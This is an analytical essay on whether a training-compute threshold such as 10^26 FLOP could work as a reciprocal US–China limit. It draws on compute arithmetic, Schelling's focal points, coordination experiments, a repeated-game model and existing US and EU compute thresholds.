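# Whether a fixed training-compute level can serve as a reciprocal limit between the United States and China

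## What a training-compute limit is and what it would have to do

A training-compute limit caps the total number of operations that a developer's computers may carry out to train an AI model. Most proposals set the limit at a power of ten, such as 10^26. Several would have the United States and China each hold their own developers to such a limit, on the understanding that the other does the same. The two states have not agreed to one. President Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI after meeting President Xi in November 2026, but they came without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The one firm point reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) concerns weapons, not training.

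### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP measures an amount of computation and is often confused with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

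Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that an Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^26 FLOP at that speed takes roughly 530,000 chip-weeks, or ten thousand A100s running for a year (longer in practice, because real training runs never keep chips at their rated speed). A developer with few chips can therefore reach the same total as one with many by training for longer.

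The number 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros, and programmers write it as 1e26. Adding one to the exponent multiplies the quantity by ten, so a developer who has used 10^25 FLOP has reached a tenth of a 10^26 FLOP limit.

Developers use computing operations in three phases. In pretraining, software adjusts the model's parameters (the stored numbers that determine its output) so that the model better predicts a very large body of general data, mostly text. Post-training is the training that follows, such as fine-tuning on narrower sets of examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. Inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a user's question.

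For pretraining there is a shortcut that needs only two facts about a model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut text. The six is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

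Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the sum is

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, lists the same figure and rates it as high-precision.

For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them on each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give a total about eighteen times too high.

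Inference needs only the first two of the six operations. A thousand-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, so about 47 billion such answers would use as much compute as training the model did. A service with hundreds of millions of users can generate that many within months, and according to the law-journal article, inference across a widely used system can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. A limit on training compute does not restrict any of this inference compute.

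### Where known training runs fall

Some well-known models compare as follows on a logarithmic scale, where each whole step is a factor of ten. The DeepSeek-V3 figure comes from the calculation above, and the others are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Place on the scale (power of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | 3.3 × 10^24 | 24.5 |
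| GPT-4 | OpenAI, US | 2.1 × 10^25 | 25.3 |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance, China | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25.4 |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu AI, China | 3.6 × 10^25 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, US | 3.8 × 10^25 | 25.6 |
| Grok-3 | xAI, US | 4.6 × 10^26 | 26.7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, US | 5 × 10^26 | 26.7 |

Some of these numbers are less certain than others. OpenAI never published the size of GPT-4, so Epoch AI estimated its training compute from the likely hardware and the length of the run. For other closed models, it had to infer compute from benchmark scores. When it tested that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

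Grok 4, from the summer of 2025, was still the largest known training run in September 2026, according to Epoch AI. That record probably reflects what companies disclose more than what they train, since the developers of the closed models of 2026 publish no compute figures. Even in September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) described the exact compute behind most frontier models as "often proprietary". Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold every seventeen months. If that pace has held since Grok 4, the largest runs are now past 10^27, but that is an extrapolation that nobody outside the companies can check.

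The table also shows the gap between the two countries. Among the models Epoch AI had listed by about mid-2025, the Chinese model with the largest estimated training compute was GLM-4-Plus, at roughly a thirteenth of Grok-3's. A limit of 10^26 FLOP at that date would have stopped xAI's Grok-3 run but no publicly known Chinese run.

### Why anyone counts operations at all

Compute became a stand-in for capability because researchers found that models' prediction error on unseen text falls along a fairly smooth curve when developers train them with more operations and increase parameters and data to match. They call these curves scaling laws. Practical abilities tend to improve along with prediction, though much less smoothly. The law-journal article cites GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before performance rose sharply at around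 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics answer that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that scoring that gives partial credit would show steady progress. This dispute may not matter much for setting a limit, since either way developers can't predict from the error curve how much compute will produce a particular dangerous skill.

The other attraction is convenience. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate training compute before starting a run, but can't test a model until it exists. The calculation takes little work, and a company that rents out chips could confirm the total without learning how the model works. Evading a threshold by cutting compute is also partly self-defeating, because it tends to produce a weaker model. But Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and this weakness matters more for some uses of a threshold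 than for others.

### Ceilings, triggers and limits between states

A compute threshold can be a ceiling, which forbids training above a stated amount, or a reporting trigger, which allows the training but imposes duties such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The thresholds governments have set so far, like the 10^25 floating-point operations in the European Union's AI Act, are reporting triggers.

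Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times the proposed maximum, and training Grok 4 used about five hundred times. The researchers deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

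A developer whose harmless model crosses a reporting trigger has to file some paperwork and run some tests, whereas a ceiling would prevent the model from being made at all. This could affect many training runs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Heim and Koessler defend compute as an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, but they argue that it should not generally decide on its own which safety measures a developer must take. Because a ban on training is about as drastic as a safety measure can be, the best-known case for compute thresholds does not justify a ceiling. The most plausible separate argument for one is that rivals may do better with a crude number they can both check than with a refined measure that neither trusts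 the other to apply.

A government can demand records from a developer, impose fines and settle in court what counts as training, but no authority has comparable power over the United States and China. Under a reciprocal limit, which each state keeps on condition that the other does too, both governments would still need a domestic ban, because companies do most of the training. If one state broke the limit, the other's main sanction would be to stop complying as well. The limit would therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it and losing the other's restraint.

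A little bookkeeping helps here. Let G be what a state gains by breaking the limit before its rival reacts, L what it loses once the rival stops holding back, and p the probability that the rival finds out. Then compliance pays when

p × L > G.

Nobody can estimate these values with confidence, but the inequality shows several ways a limit could fail. Secret training lowers p. If the rival can get everything it wants while staying under the limit, its restraint is worth little, so L shrinks. A government convinced that the first country to build a much stronger system wins permanently will estimate G to be higher than any plausible L.

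### Four conditions for a fixed number

A fixed compute number could serve as a reciprocal limit only if both states chose the same number, counted operations the same way, and could detect each other's breaches. The number would also have to keep representing something both states value.

At least for now, the United States and China would need something besides evidence about risk to agree on a number. If Scher and colleagues are right that nobody knows where the danger begins, then 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 are all defensible, and each would affect the two countries' developers differently.

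Even if the United States and China both agree to a limit of 10^26 FLOP, they may mean different things by it, because there is no standard method for measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, while the EU's AI Act points towards a cumulative total that also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler considered the difference minor in 2024, when fine-tuning usually added around 1% to pretraining compute and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. Developers have since put much larger budgets into reinforcement learning. But even an extra 14% would bring a run with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining to 1.08 × 10^26, so the run would comply with the treaty only if fine-tuning didn't count. A regulator could easily clear this up with a developer, but two adversaries might each conclude that the other is cheating.

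Each country would also need a way to detect a breach by the other. Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments could locate and monitor. Without that kind of access, a rival has to rely on outside evidence, which can be imprecise. Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates have an error factor of 2.2, so an estimate of exactly 10^26 is compatible with a true figure of 4.5 × 10^25, well within a 10^26 limit, or 2.2 × 10^26, more than double it. Intelligence agencies have better sources than benchmark scores, but their task would be harder, because a state that secretly broke the limit would be unlikely to publish the model for others to test.

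The limit also has to keep corresponding to something both sides want to prevent, but developers can get more capability from 10^26 operations every year. The law-journal article cites research estimating that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. That makes four doublings in three years, so a developer who stayed at the limit could then build a model that would have required sixteen times as much compute at the start. Scher and colleagues expect this, and their draft treaty restricts research on better algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

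## Focal points and bright lines between adversaries

If the United States and China can't use evidence to decide where to set a limit, they need another way to arrive at the same number. Adversaries have managed something similar in wartime, when they wanted to stop a conflict from growing but couldn't negotiate or didn't trust each other's promises. The standard explanation comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), he describes a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed on a meeting place. The husband can't simply predict where his wife will go, because she is trying to predict where he will go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too.

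### Schelling's puzzles

Schelling tried a set of coordination problems on what he called an unscientific sample of respondents, who won if they gave the same answer as a partner they couldn't talk to.

| Task | What people answered |
|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | 36 heads, 6 tails |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | 24 of 41 ticked the top-left square |
| Divide $100 into two piles | 36 of 41 made equal piles |
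| Write any positive number | Two-fifths wrote 1 |
| Name an amount of money | 12 of 41 wrote $1,000,000, and all but 3 wrote a power of ten |
| Meet someone in New York City | A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station |

Two people who each ticked one of sixteen squares at random would match one time in sixteen. At the rates Schelling found, about one pair in three would have matched on the top-left square alone.

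People also coordinated better on an answer that was the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who headed for the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones. Similarly, almost everybody answered the money question with a power of ten, but there are many of those, and fewer than a third of the respondents chose the same one.

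The answers also depended on who was asked. Schelling told the Richmond Fed in an interview that many of his respondents were students at Yale, in New England, where he was teaching in the 1950s. Grand Central was obvious to them, but it might not have been to people from Chicago.

In other puzzles the players had conflicting interests. In one, player A got $3 and player B got $2 if both named heads, the amounts were reversed if both named tails, and neither got anything if they differed. Sixteen of 22 As and 15 of 22 Bs chose heads, so most of the Bs accepted the worse deal. In a military version, each player commanded troops on a map with a river and had to draw the line they would occupy, knowing that either an overlap or a gap between the two sides' lines would cause a fight. Twenty-eight players drew their line exactly along the river, while the fifteen who ignored it drew fourteen different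 lines.

Schelling's tax puzzle may be the most relevant to compute. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a $25 tax bill without talking, and most chose to pay $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details such as family size and spending habits, most people in both income groups split the bill equally instead. He thought the extra details had obscured the subtler rule and left only the cruder one. Negotiators over AI would also have many extra details to consider, which may favour a crude compute number over a more refined measure of danger.

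### Why limits in war are conspicuous

Schelling argued that something similar happens even when people can talk. Most bargains have a range of outcomes that both sides would accept rather than walk away, and each side knows the other could concede a little more. Talks end at a point from which neither expects the other to retreat. A negotiator who has been demanding 60 percent can fall back to 50 and hold there, but if he falls back to 49, the other side will assume he'll keep conceding. His only argument for 50 may be "If not here, where?", and Schelling thought this could be enough.

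Schelling used the same reasoning to explain why some wars stay limited. Germany and the Western Allies didn't use poison gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, and the understanding was largely tacit. A rule permitting some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, whereas "no gas" needed no explanation. In Korea, water surrounded most of the battlefield and a river marked the northern border, so both sides could recognise geographical limits. They also kept to a distinction between atomic weapons and all others. Schelling doubted that they could have tacitly settled on a maximum size for atomic weapons, because no size except zero stands out from those near it. There was little restraint within the limits, and Schelling describes the fighting in Korea as "all out" in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some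 degree of collaboration between adversaries*.

His general conclusion was that tacit agreements need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. This seems to count against a compute limit. A training run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP differs from one of 10^26 only in degree, much as a slightly larger bomb differs from a smaller one. The limit that differs in kind would be a ban on all training, but even the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows small runs.

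But Schelling drew that conclusion about adversaries who communicate badly or not at all, and the American and Chinese governments can talk. His 50 percent example also shows that a point on a continuous scale can stand out if arithmetic or custom marks it. A round number such as 10^26 operations might stand out in this way, but it would be a weaker marker than a river because nothing physical changes there.

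### Focal points, bright lines and norms

A limit can be a focal point, a bright line or a norm, and the three are easy to confuse. A **focal point** is a conspicuous outcome that parties converge on because each expects the other to expect it. A **bright line** is a rule clear enough that an observer who knows the facts can establish a breach without making a judgement of degree. A **norm** is a rule that members of a group keep, even when breaking it would benefit them, partly because they think breaking it is wrong and expect others to condemn it.

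A limit of 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP would be a bright line but not a focal point. If both sides count compute the same way, every training run is either over the limit or not. But Washington has no reason to expect Beijing to settle on 3.7 × 10^25 rather than 3.6 × 10^25 or 4 × 10^25.

A total ban on military AI is the simplest prohibition available, which makes it a natural focal point, but it isn't a bright line. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre point out that "No AI" is less clear than a ban on gas, because it may be hard to tell whether a given technology counts as AI.

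A vague rule is easy to cross in small steps. Anne-Marie Slaughter's introduction to Schelling (1966), *Arms and Influence*, retells his story of a child whose parent has told him not to go into the water. The child puts his feet in and says he isn't "in" the water. If the parent accepts this, he goes a little further, and soon the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight. A country could stretch a promise to avoid "very large" training runs in the same way, but it would have less room to stretch a promise to stay below 10^26.

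Establishing a norm usually takes longer than drawing a bright line. In his 2008 preface to *Arms and Influence*, Schelling recalls that the Eisenhower administration had officially declared nuclear weapons "conventional". President Johnson rejected that description in 1964, citing nineteen years in which no country had used one. By 2008, Schelling could count five or six wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them, including the war that the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan. He called the resulting taboo an asset to be treasured. The distinction between using a nuclear weapon and not using one had existed since 1945, but the record of restraint took decades to build. A new compute limit would start without such a record, and without an event like Hiroshima to make the reason for it vivid.

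### What later experiments found

Schelling's samples were small, and his results did not show whether people who chose heads were coordinating or just liked heads. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, developed a method for separating the two. Some participants picked whatever they liked from a set, then earned money for guessing what somebody else had picked. The researchers compared these answers with those of people trying to match a partner. According to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a review of the field, researchers have since widely replicated the basic result that people easily find focal points when every successful match pays everyone the same.

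People don't always find a focal point, though. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) gave students in San Diego three shuffled cards and offered $5 to each member of a pair who chose the same one. When the cards named two obscure American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% of the 75 players chose Tianjin. When the cards named Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, the choices split 33%, 29% and 38%, which is no better than chance. Yet 92% of another group picked Shanghai when asked to find the odd one out. The players could evidently see what distinguished Shanghai, but most didn't use it to coordinate when all three names were famous. Two governments trying to settle on 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 might have the same trouble.

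Gneezy and Rottenstreich also discuss earlier experiments by Bardsley and colleagues in the Netherlands and England. Among Dutch players who saw Mannheim in a list with four European capitals, 44% chose Mannheim, the odd one out, when trying to match, compared with 17% when guessing what somebody else had freely picked. Among English players with a similar list, in which Calais was the odd one out, 61% chose Paris, the most famous city. Each group did fairly well using its own method, but a Dutch player paired with an English one might have failed to match. Some features probably stand out everywhere. *A notion of prominence for games* (2021) quotes earlier researchers who put colours and simple geometric shapes in that category but treated other kinds of prominence as dependent on culture.

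The most serious challenge to Schelling concerns players who want different outcomes. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked people to imagine that they and a University of Chicago student each had to go to one of two Chicago skyscrapers, the famous Sears Tower or the lesser-known AT&T Building. When meeting at either building paid both players the same, 90% of the 60 participants chose the Sears Tower. Two people choosing at that rate would meet 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

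The researchers then made the payoffs differ by a dollar. Meeting at one building would give one player $100 and the other $101, and meeting at the other building would reverse the amounts. Only 60% of 99 participants now chose the Sears Tower. At that rate, two people would meet 52% of the time, compared with 50% if both chose at random.

Schelling's figures suggest the same conclusion, although he interpreted them more optimistically. When the prizes were equal, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails, which implies that two players would match about 76% of the time. With prizes of $3 and $2, the rate falls to about 58%.

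*Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* found that raising the stakes improved coordination when the payoffs were equal but made no difference when they were unequal. This suggests that people's trouble coordinating on unequal payoffs isn't just a result of giving little thought to small, hypothetical sums.

There is a partial reply in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013), where players claimed valuable objects from a common stock instead of choosing a meeting place. The display included cues that linked particular objects to particular players without changing what anything was worth. These cues were powerful focal points and reduced the amount of available money that went to waste. Perhaps it's easier to accept a hint about what belongs to whom than a hint about which of two unequal deals both players must share. The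 group's later results, in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019), were less encouraging. The researchers told players only their own payoffs, hoping to weaken the sense of conflict, but the players still paid attention to those payoffs and the cues had little effect on coordination.

A single compute limit looks more like the skyscraper game than the division of objects, because both states would have to settle on the same option and it would almost certainly suit one of them better. The United States and China therefore shouldn't count on reaching a number by tacit understanding alone. But they can negotiate, which the players in most of these experiments could not. *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014) reports that players who could negotiate up to a deadline strongly tended to agree on efficient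 divisions, in games where the cues sometimes pointed to other outcomes. A conspicuous number seems more likely to help the two states finish a deal they both already want than to get them to start negotiating.

### When restraint pays

None of these games includes a temptation to cheat. Once both players have chosen the Sears Tower, neither can gain by secretly going somewhere else. A state that has agreed to a compute limit may well gain by secretly exceeding it, so states can break a limit even when it is a clear focal point.

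The theory of repeated games gives a condition for when it would. Divide time into equal periods, and suppose that in each period a state receives

- R if both states keep the limit,
- P if both race, and
- T if it breaks the limit while its rival still keeps it.

T is larger than R, since otherwise there would be no temptation, and R is larger than P, since otherwise there would be no reason for a limit. A payoff that arrives one period later is worth only d times as much, where d is between 0 and 1. The rival takes L periods to detect a breach, and after that both states race for good. (L here is a length of time, not the loss for which it stood in the inequality p × L > G.)

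A state that always keeps the limit receives R in every period, which adds up to

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

A state that breaks the limit receives T for L periods and P in every period after that:

T × (1 − d^L) / (1 − d) + d^L × P / (1 − d).

Keeping the limit is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives

R ≥ T × (1 − d^L) + d^L × P,

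and rearranging gives

**d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).**

The left side shrinks as detection takes longer, because the punishment comes later. The right side is the extra payoff from cheating divided by everything the cheater stands to lose once both states race.

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9 per quarter, the right side is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48, the rival has to detect a breach within six quarters. Keeping the limit is worth 30, while breaking it is worth about 28.7 if detection takes six quarters and about 30.9 if it takes seven.

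These payoffs are made up, and the answer is quite sensitive to them:

| What changes from the example | T | R | P | d | Longest lag at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 6 quarters |
| The state is more patient | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 13 quarters |
| The state is less patient | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 3 quarters |
| Cheating pays more | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 quarters |
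| Mutual restraint is worth less | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 quarters |

The condition has to hold for each state under its own payoffs. If the United States could tolerate a lag of six quarters and China only two, American evasion would have to be detected within six quarters and Chinese evasion within two.

The model also assumes that a cheater loses its advantage as soon as the rival finds out, which may be wrong for AI. Suppose a secret lead still gave the cheater a payoff of 3 per quarter after the rival started racing. Mutual restraint also yields 3, so the punishment would leave it no worse off than restraint, and the cheater would gain by cheating however quickly the rival noticed.

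Many limits may meet the condition, and a focal point can then help the states choose among them, but it can't make an unsustainable limit sustainable. Suppose that detection takes four quarters, and that one limit has the payoffs of the original example while a stricter limit has those in the last row of the table. The stricter limit would fail however conspicuous its number was, because restraint under it is worthwhile only if detection takes no more than two quarters.

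Brightness and norms, by contrast, can affect the condition itself. A bright line reduces L by shortening arguments over whether a breach has occurred. A year of such argument would add four quarters to L. A norm can lower T because a government that cheats could face consequences such as condemnation abroad or resistance from its own scientists. If T fell from 5 to 4 in the original example, the longest tolerable lag would rise from six quarters to ten.

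### Clarity and reciprocity in past arms control

The historical record fits this emphasis on reciprocity. Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether states keep it, and that fear of a matching response matters much more. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation of the law of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Before ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol on gas, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if another country failed to comply.

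Lamberth and Scharre also argue that simplicity makes it easier for adversaries to coordinate. In wartime, states have generally complied better with complete bans, such as those on landmines or chemical weapons, than with rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, such as restrictions on how they could use submarines and bombers. But this may partly reflect which weapons states were willing to give up. Lamberth and Scharre themselves say that arms control most often succeeds for weapons that aren't especially valuable, and both governments regard advanced AI as very valuable.

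A limit that states can cross by accident is also fragile. Britain and Germany began the Second World War avoiding attacks on each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. The repeated-game model has the same weakness, because even an accidental violation triggers permanent punishment. A compute limit would need a way to handle a company that miscounts its operations or a laboratory that disobeys its own government.

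Even a clear rule can fail to achieve its purpose. Before the First World War, the European powers had drawn a reasonably bright line against poison gas, but it covered only gas delivered by projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre describe as technically allowable. Developers could similarly evade a limit on training operations if they found another way to reach the same capability.

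The best precedents for a numerical limit are probably the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. Many of their rules were complicated, but Lamberth and Scharre suggest that they worked because only two parties had to agree and because the treaties limited what states built in peacetime, not what they used in war. A compute limit between the United States and China would have both advantages, but a count of arithmetic operations is harder for a rival to observe than a missile. The Cold War treaties often restricted whole classes of missiles, which a rival could see, instead of only those carrying nuclear warheads, which it couldn't easily pick out.

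## The compute thresholds already written into law

Since 2023, American and European lawmakers have attached duties in domestic law to particular amounts of training compute. No two states have yet limited each other's training runs, so compute limits have no arms-control record like that of missile limits. The best available evidence of how a compute threshold works after adoption is therefore how lawmakers have treated these domestic ones.

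### How 10^26 spread

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" (Federal Register, 2023). They had to describe how they protected the model from theft and give the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth as much.

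A third threshold applied to hardware. Owners had to report any single-site computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, the rated speed of about 320,000 A100s. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in eleven and a half days.

All three numbers were interim, and the order required the Secretary of Commerce to replace them and keep the replacements up to date. The section that sets the numbers gives no reason for any of them. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order four months later, on his first day back in office.

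By then California's legislature had copied the number. Senate Bill 1047, introduced in February 2024, applied to models trained with a "quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", which is the order's wording. Legislators later added a second test, that the compute cost more than $100 million. A California State Assembly bill analysis shows that legislators didn't expect 10^26 to last, because a new state body would have chosen its own figure from 2027. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

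Exactly a year after the veto, California enacted a milder law, SB 53, which keeps the same phrase. Under the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer above the threshold must publish a short report when it releases a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage.

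MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that SB 1047 and the early version of New York's RAISE Act both combined a compute threshold with a dollar test, whereas California's SB 53 had no dollar test for the model itself. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how New York amended its act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's. The amended text from the New York State Senate defines a frontier model in almost exactly the same words as SB 53.

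Illinois became the third state to use the template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its law, SB 315, adds a yearly independent audit for the largest developers but keeps the template's compute threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces that threshold directly to Biden's order, which had not been in force for well over a year.

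Two proposals in Washington would write a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations into federal law. The draft Great American AI Act largely follows the states' definition of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, summarised in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), uses 10^26 as its base threshold and adds higher tiers based on how much a company spends on AI development.

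The executive branch has dropped the compute threshold that the states have kept. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a Trump administration order that sets up a voluntary regime for "frontier models" without a compute number, leaving the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count. This matters for a deal with China because the president's officials would negotiate it.

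### Lawmakers who chose 10^25

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, more than seven months after Biden's order. Article 51 sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the 10^26 in Biden's order. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, test the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold, and it can also designate a model trained with less compute if it finds the model equally capable. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10^25 as the EU threshold in September 2026.

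The Biden administration also used a threshold of 10^25 operations in the Treasury's outbound-investment rule, which took effect in January 2025 and restricts American investment in Chinese developers of certain technologies. As issued, the rule prohibited investments in companies developing AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequences. Investors had to notify the Treasury of deals involving systems above 10^23.

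| Law | Threshold | What it applies to models above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | Reports to the federal government | Ended January 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 51 (EU) | 10^25 | Risk assessment, testing, security, incident reports | In force |
| Outbound-investment rule (US Treasury) | 10^25; 10^24 for biological data; 10^23 for notification | A ban on American investment in the developer, or a duty to notify | Took effect January 2025 |
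| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 | Published reports, incident reports | Enacted September 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 10^26 | Similar to California | Enacted, then amended in 2026 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 10^26 | Similar to California, plus yearly audits of large developers | Enacted 2026 |

The Treasury rule comes closest to a ceiling because it forbids certain American investments outright, but it doesn't limit training itself. A Chinese company can still train a model with more than 10^25 operations if it's willing to do without American money, and the United States accepted no limit in return.

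*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that China may have been considering thresholds of its own, but the legal text it cites is a draft AI law published by Chinese scholars in March 2024, not a government bill. The draft would put special duties on foundation models that reach "a certain level" in compute, parameters or scale of use, without giving a number. It suggests that Chinese legal thinkers find compute a natural thing to regulate, but it gives no reason to think that officials in Beijing already see 10^26, or any other figure, as an obvious threshold.

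### Reasons for the numbers

When anyone gave a reason for choosing a number, it was usually about which companies or models the law would cover. The law-journal article distinguishes two approaches. Some policymakers wanted a threshold at the level of the leading models of the day, and 10^25 covered GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Others wanted a threshold above every model already released, and 10^26 was roughly five times the estimated compute of GPT-4.

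Neither approach leads to a unique number. Lines at 5 × 10^25 and at 10^27, which some proposals favoured, would also have been above GPT-4. The reasoning behind SB 53 was more about money than danger. In a statement reproduced by the California Legislature, the bill's supporters said that it would affect only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train the most advanced models. In the law's findings, the Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but acknowledged that their models might also become dangerous one day.

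These numbers described the frontier at a particular moment, so they soon fell behind it. By the summer of 2025, Grok 4 had used five times as much compute as the 10^26 threshold. California's legislators anticipated this and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definition so that it still covers models "at the frontier".

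California wants its threshold to rise with the frontier so that the law doesn't burden developers who have fallen behind. Two rivals would adopt a reciprocal ceiling for the opposite purpose, to stop the frontier from moving past it. If California raises its threshold to 10^27, its law will be working as intended, but raising a treaty's ceiling to that level would release both sides from most of the restraint they had promised.

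### How many models are over the line

The law-journal article, published after Trump revoked the executive order, reported no known model above 10^26 operations. As far as the public record showed, no model had crossed the order's main threshold while the order was in force. Grok-3 and Grok 4 have since passed that threshold.

According to Crowell & Moring's 2026 summary of the Illinois law, "only a handful" of models currently exceed 10^26, the most widely copied threshold in AI law. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, since the total would have to grow several times over within months. The handful probably includes only models whose compute outsiders could estimate, so the true number is unknown.

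Interpolating between the two forecast dates at a steady growth rate puts the number at about 55 at the start of 2028 and a little over 100 by the end of that year. A slowdown in chip supply or a shift away from large training runs would change these figures.

Epoch AI's estimates put at least six models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, including the Chinese models Doubao-pro and GLM-4-Plus. The threshold therefore already covers developers in both the United States and China.

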